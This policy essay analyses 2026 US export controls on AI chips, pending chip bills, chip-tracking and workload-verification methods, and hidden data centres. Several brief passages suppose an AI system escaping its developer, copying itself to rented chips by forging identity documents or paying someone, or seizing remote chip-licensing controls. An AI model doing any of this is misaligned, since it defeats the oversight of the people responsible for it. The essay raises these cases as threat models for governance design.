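A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 extended export controls to renting chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company based in China or another listed country access to more than 12 million TPP. Linked data centres count as one. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule also covers middlemen who train models for such companies.

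The duty continues after the sale, so a data centre in Brazil that starts renting its chips to a Chinese company two years after buying them may need a licence then. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get one. The rule also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that report their shipments. It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights.

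The limit of 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed Meta achieved, 750 chips perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second. A company that rented just under the limit would need four years to train Llama 3 405B but a little over seven months to match the estimated training compute of Kimi K2.5. In a year it could perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations, slightly below the European threshold. The limit therefore makes it hard to train the largest models on rented chips, but companies can still train good models on them.

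A limit of 750 chips leaves much more room for running models than for training them. If one copy of a frontier model needs a few dozen chips, 750 chips could run about 20 copies, which might be enough for an intelligence service to look for weaknesses in another country's computer networks. People who fear that kind of misuse would want a lower limit, but those who mainly fear that a new system will escape its developer have less reason to want one, because new frontier systems have usually come from larger clusters.

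People who fear misalignment might even prefer that Chinese companies rent chips abroad. The operator of a data centre in Malaysia can see who its customers are and cut them off, which no foreign regulator can do to a customer using Huawei chips in Shanghai. The rental contract could also require safety tests before a large training run. This oversight ends when the customer takes a copy of the finished model home. People who fear China's military are worried about that copy, so supervising the training run does little to reassure them.

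The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau used to tell companies that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. The bureau had also backed a bill that would have given it the power to regulate this service, which suggests that officials doubted they already had it.

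### The bills before Congress

Eastland reports that in early December 2026, congressional leaders and committee chairs agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop Nvidia and other companies from selling chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Blackwell chips are a generation newer than the H200. The act also contains provisions against renting such chips to Chinese AI companies through data centres abroad, and these could give the November rule a firmer legal basis.

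The Match Act concerns the machines that make chips. It would direct American officials to negotiate with allies first and then impose restrictions on foreign companies such as the Dutch firm ASML. An earlier version would have barred these companies from maintaining restricted machines that Chinese factories already own. The current version would allow this maintenance with American permission. The third bill, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to track exported chips.

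None of this was law when Eastland wrote. The House had passed its version of the defence bill in July by 219 votes to 206, but the Senate had failed to start debate on its own, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Both chambers still had to pass the final text, and the president had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the chip bills have a good chance.

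The Match Act better suits someone who fears misalignment and hopes for an agreement, because it would help keep the supply of chips concentrated while governments negotiate. It also suits someone who fears China's military, since Chinese factories couldn't supply the military with advanced chips if they were unable to make them. Both groups would have to accept the risk that China responds by working harder to develop its own chipmaking machines.

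The Overwatch Act's 18-month minimum is a bigger problem for the misalignment case than for the military one. If the act became law around the start of 2027, the ban could end in the middle of 2028. Members of the AI Futures Project give median dates between 2027 and 2030 for AI that can do all of a company's software engineering, the point at which they favor aggressive pacing. The ban might therefore expire just when they most wanted a lead to use. A military planner would also prefer a longer ban, but would already have benefited from every month in which China's army had fewer advanced chips.

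## What would chip tracking have to show to serve both aims?

An export licence does little if nobody can tell a year later where the chips are or who is using them. Chip tracking should show this through the three checks that Avellar and Grunewald distinguish: where a chip is, who uses it and what it is used for. Keeping chips from a hostile army depends mostly on checking location and user, while limiting everybody's training runs depends mostly on checking use, which is the hardest of the three.

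### Where a chip is

In the timing method, a server at a known place sends a chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its manufacturer stored inside it and returns the result, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

greatest distance = signal speed × delay ÷ 2

Light travels about 300,000 kilometres a second in air. If a signal to the chip and its reply take 10 milliseconds in total, the chip is at most 300,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometres away. Light is about a third slower in optical fibre, so over an ordinary internet connection the limit is about 1,000 kilometres.

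Suppose the server is in Singapore. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres away, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 30 milliseconds, or 45 through fibre. A reply in 10 milliseconds rules out mainland China, but it doesn't show that the chip is in Singapore, because Kuala Lumpur is also within range. Replies to a server in Hanoi would have to be much faster to rule out China, since Guangzhou is only about 800 kilometres away. Measurements from several servers narrow the area. In TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China*, the former engineer Tim Fist says the method can identify the country.

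A slow reply proves almost nothing about where a chip is, because the chip may be in Beijing, it may be nearby on a congested network, or its owner may be deliberately delaying the signal. A missing reply is just as ambiguous, since the chip could be broken, switched off or still in a warehouse. Even a fast reply shows only where the chip's secret key is. If someone extracted the key, an accomplice in Singapore could use it to answer for a chip running in Beijing.

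Avellar and Grunewald add that an attacker could take over one of the servers, or use a fast private cable to make a chip seem closer than it is. The cable trick works if the checker estimates distance from typical internet delays, which are longer than the physical minimum. Avellar and Grunewald still rate the method as highly effective, and estimate that it would cost less than $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers.

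Another method also works for chips that are switched off. Officials pick a serial number at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate. An owner who has sold the chip to a smuggler can't send it. Staff would have to check for fakes, since prosecutors allege that one smuggling ring showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial numbers.

### Who uses it, and for what

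To check a user in high-risk cases, Avellar and Grunewald propose that exporters collect the names of the customer's owners, directors and parent companies and compare them with the government's lists of restricted buyers. For example, a company in Kuala Lumpur might have a clean record and a real office but be 60 per cent owned by a holding company that belongs to a restricted Chinese firm. Automated services can trace such ownership through public filings, but only as far as the filings are complete. Because the check takes place before the sale, it misses any later change of owner or new tenant.

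To track use, they propose that auditors calculate how much computing a cloud company supplies to each customer from the number of chips, the speed they achieved and the time they ran. A customer that rents 1,000 chips rated at 1,000 trillion operations per second, and achieves 40 per cent of that speed for 30 days, performs about 10^24 operations. That is the ceiling on training in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. But the customer could have used those operations to answer users' questions or simulate the weather, so the total doesn't show whether the customer trained a model.

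A customer can also split a training run among several cloud companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a calculation that the 5.8 × 10^23 operations used to train BLOOM, a multilingual language model, could be hidden as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 each. To catch this, cloud companies would have to share information about their customers, as banks do to detect fraud.

### Which facts each aim needs

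An official who wants to keep chips from China's army doesn't need to know most facts about workloads. If a thousand licensed chips leave a data centre in Thailand and turn up in a military laboratory, the violation has occurred even if nobody has switched them on. The official does need to know who is using the chips, because a Chinese company can rent a chip that stays in Thailand. The workload matters mainly when a permitted customer might be working for a forbidden one.

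Checks on location and user would have found nothing wrong with the cluster on which Meta trained Llama 3 405B, because the chips were where they were supposed to be and their user was known. Yet at the speed Meta achieved, the cluster passed 10^24 operations in less than two days. Enforcing a ceiling on training therefore requires measuring the workload, in American data centres as well as foreign ones. Most of the world's AI supercomputing performance is in the United States, so a system that tracked only exported chips would miss most of the computing that such a ceiling is supposed to limit.

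People who fear misuse by criminals gain less from either kind of tracking. Avellar and Grunewald concede that some of the most worrying uses, such as work on weapons of mass destruction, may not need exceptional amounts of compute. A small group could rent enough, or use chips that were never exported. Identity checks on cloud customers could still deter some criminals. They might also help against an AI system copying itself to rented chips, because somebody would have to open the account. But a capable system might forge the documents or pay a person to open it.

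### Which methods are ready

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to working. The ratings are one researcher's judgement of the published literature. The table shows the ratings for the mechanisms most relevant to the two aims.

| What the method checks or controls | Method | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Physical inspection | Usable now |
| Location | Timing signals, in software | Near-term |
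| User | Identity checks by cloud companies | Near-term |
| Size of the workload | Cloud companies' billing records | Usable now |
| Size of the workload | A tamper-resistant counter in the chip | Needs research |
| Kind of workload | Software that recognises training from power and network use | Usable now if the data centre cooperates |
| Size and kind of the workload | Proof of training | Needs research |
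| Start of a training run | Cryptographic approval by several parties | Speculative |

Most of the tools an export official needs are usable or nearly so, but a treaty limiting training would rely on methods that still need research. For instance, software that recognises training has reached 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against people who disguise their workloads. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but engineers designed the counters for finding faults, and the chip's owner can access them through the chip's firmware.

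Proof of training lets an inspector spot-check a developer's account of how it trained a model. During training, the developer saves copies of the model's parameters at intervals and records which data it used between them. The inspector picks one interval, repeats the training from the first saved copy on a computer that both sides trust, and checks whether this produces the next copy. If it does, the developer probably trained the model as declared. The inspector must also account for the developer's other chips, or a second, undeclared run could go unnoticed. No existing protocol is both provably secure and efficient enough for a frontier model.

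The likely cheats also differ. An exporter mostly worries about smugglers and front companies, while under a treaty the suspect may be a government that owns the chips and has laboratories that can open them and alter their circuits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that altering thousands of chips one by one would be impractical even for a government. It recommends designing chips so that tampering leaves traces an inspector can find, since tampering probably can't be prevented entirely. A secret flaw added at the factory would be more serious because it could affect every chip produced there.

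### Chips that nobody has declared

Even perfect checks on known chips would miss a hidden data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, split treaty enforcement into three tasks: stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They expect the third task to fail first as the compute needed for a violation falls. Inspectors can cut the power to a building they know about, and few factories make advanced chips, but a small data centre looks like any other building.

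The table gives their descriptions of what an observer would see and the time each site would need to perform 10^24 operations if each chip ran as fast as Meta's did.

| Size in H100 chips | Power | What is visible from outside | Time for 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment unusual for a building of its size | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 29 days |
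| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 9½ months |

One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore put the practical detection limit at about 10,000 H100s, but note that this rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They would not rule out that a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could go undiscovered.

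This is a problem for people who fear misalignment and want a low ceiling on training, because a smaller data centre can break a lower ceiling. A single container could reach 10^24 operations in about ten months. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would therefore start monitoring at clusters of 16 H100s. The same container would need about 800 years to reach 10^27 operations, and 10,000 chips would need about eight years.

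Sales records can narrow the search. According to figures that Koopmanschap and Barten take from Epoch AI, researchers using public information could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Many of the others probably have known owners too, which leaves perhaps a million unaccounted for. Tracking chips for export control would directly help a later treaty, because inspectors wouldn't have to search for chips that officials had already followed from the factory. The benefit would be smaller if strict controls also led people to hide more chips.

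### The Chip Security Act

A bipartisan group of eight House members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Its sponsors want to stop AI chips from being smuggled to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026, and it is one of the three chip bills planned for inclusion in the annual defence bill.

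*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version of the bill, which would require exported advanced chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, which could be software or hardware that reports a chip's location, company attestations, or periodic audits of the data centre, which would suit sites not connected to the internet. These options differ greatly in strength because a smuggler can sign a false attestation far more easily than fake a fast reply to a timing signal.

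Commerce would have one year from enactment to require a mechanism, and one year to make exporters report chips whose status the mechanism can't confirm. The original bill allowed 180 days for each. Commerce would also have two years to study stronger mechanisms and two more to decide whether to require them. If the bill became law around the start of 2027, stronger mechanisms might not arrive until early 2031. By then, according to the median forecasts of the AI Futures Project's members, AI would be doing all of a leading company's software engineering.

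Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits could be announced in advance, giving an owner time to move incriminating items before the inspectors arrived. The objection is sound, but Commerce could deal with it by requiring surprise visits. Rehman also wants a register of every exported chip's location and user, which the committee's version allows but doesn't require. A treaty would need such a register, but an export official could manage with reports of missing chips.

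The duty applies only to chips that leave the United States. The mechanism has to show whether they have gone to a forbidden destination, but it doesn't have to show what they computed. The act would therefore directly serve people who fear a hostile state, while helping people who want a limit on training only by building up records and experience.

### Is tracking untested?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, called the required tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, replied that prototypes already run on H100s. It also objected to the trade groups' demand that tracking be validated at global scale before any requirement takes effect, because that would require deploying it first. The prototypes show that the timing method can work, but not how often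 it would raise false alarms across millions of chips or how well it would resist people with a strong motive to cheat.

Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who co-sponsored the act, says that Nvidia privately disagreed with its trade group. He told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives reacted to the act's requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said that they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation, so the claim rests on his recollection.

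Nvidia's conduct is better evidence. In December 2025, it announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that customers could use to monitor their chips, including their location. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in the region had to join Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. On November 30, the day before its chief executive was due to testify in Congress, Nvidia said it would require the software from every "neocloud" (a company that specialises in renting out AI chips) outside the United States.

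The program sends data from the servers to a service that Nvidia runs. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the program also gives cryptographic proof that the hardware is genuine, but only for Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin line, not for H100s and H200s. Nvidia has also promised physical checks after delivery. Nvidia gave no date for the new requirement and, as TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out, no penalty for ignoring it.

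A company that requires its customers to install tracking software would struggle to argue that tracking is infeasible. But at the time of the announcement, Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 chips, about one in 200 of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count. That figure measures how widely customers use the software, not how much smuggling it stops.

The same software could be a first step towards checking how chips are used. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it records power use, how busy each chip is and how chips exchange data. Programs that recognise when chips are training an AI model rely on similar measurements. A regulator would still need the legal right to see the software's data, and would need data from American data centres, which Nvidia's requirement doesn't cover.

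### Objections that hold on either view of AI

Tracking could become surveillance. A chip's location reveals little about anyone's private life, but a record of its work could show that a drug company has started a large project, or which group is running a model that the government dislikes. Tracking chips to limit training therefore intrudes more on privacy than tracking them to stop smuggling. One proposal is for cloud companies to count each customer's chip-hours and send a warning when the total nears a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Exempting small users also helps, but this becomes harder as the limit on training falls. A rule that starts at 16 chips, for example, would reach many university laboratories. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, stronger privacy usually means weaker verification.

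Nvidia has objected mainly on security grounds. In August 2025, it argued that a kill switch or hidden backdoor would give hackers a way in, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). This argument is stronger against kill switches than against tracking, because a chip can answer a timing signal without giving anyone the power to turn it off. Fleet Intelligence, for example, can't disable a chip, and customers install it themselves and anyone can inspect its code. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft of the Chip Security Act prohibiting features that would weaken cybersecurity or disable chips without due process.

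Foster wants to go further, and told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a bill requiring a licence to operate advanced chips. The licence would be verified before a chip could connect. In one design for such licences, a chip slows to 1 per cent of its normal performance when its licence expires. A hacker or a misaligned AI system might take over the licensing, as with any remote off switch. Long licences would give people time to notice a takeover and respond, but would also let a smuggled chip run for longer.

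Other countries have their own reason to object. If Washington can watch or slow the chips in a Brazilian data centre, Brazil depends on Washington's goodwill for part of its economy. Some designers would require approval from a majority of a group of governments before anyone could disable a chip, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no detailed plan for such a system. A treaty would at least apply in both directions, since the United States would also have to let foreign inspectors check its data centres, which export tracking does not require.

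Whoever runs the tracking system also gains power at home. Officials could use a register of chips to favour established companies or to find the computers of political opponents. Publishing the designs would let outsiders see what data a chip reports, and independent auditors could hold the detailed records and pass on only suspected violations. Requiring several governments to approve a large training run would stop any of them from acting alone. Joint approval would be less reassuring to someone who thinks AI is a tool and fears governments most, because governments that distrust each other may still agree to restrict what their citizens can run.
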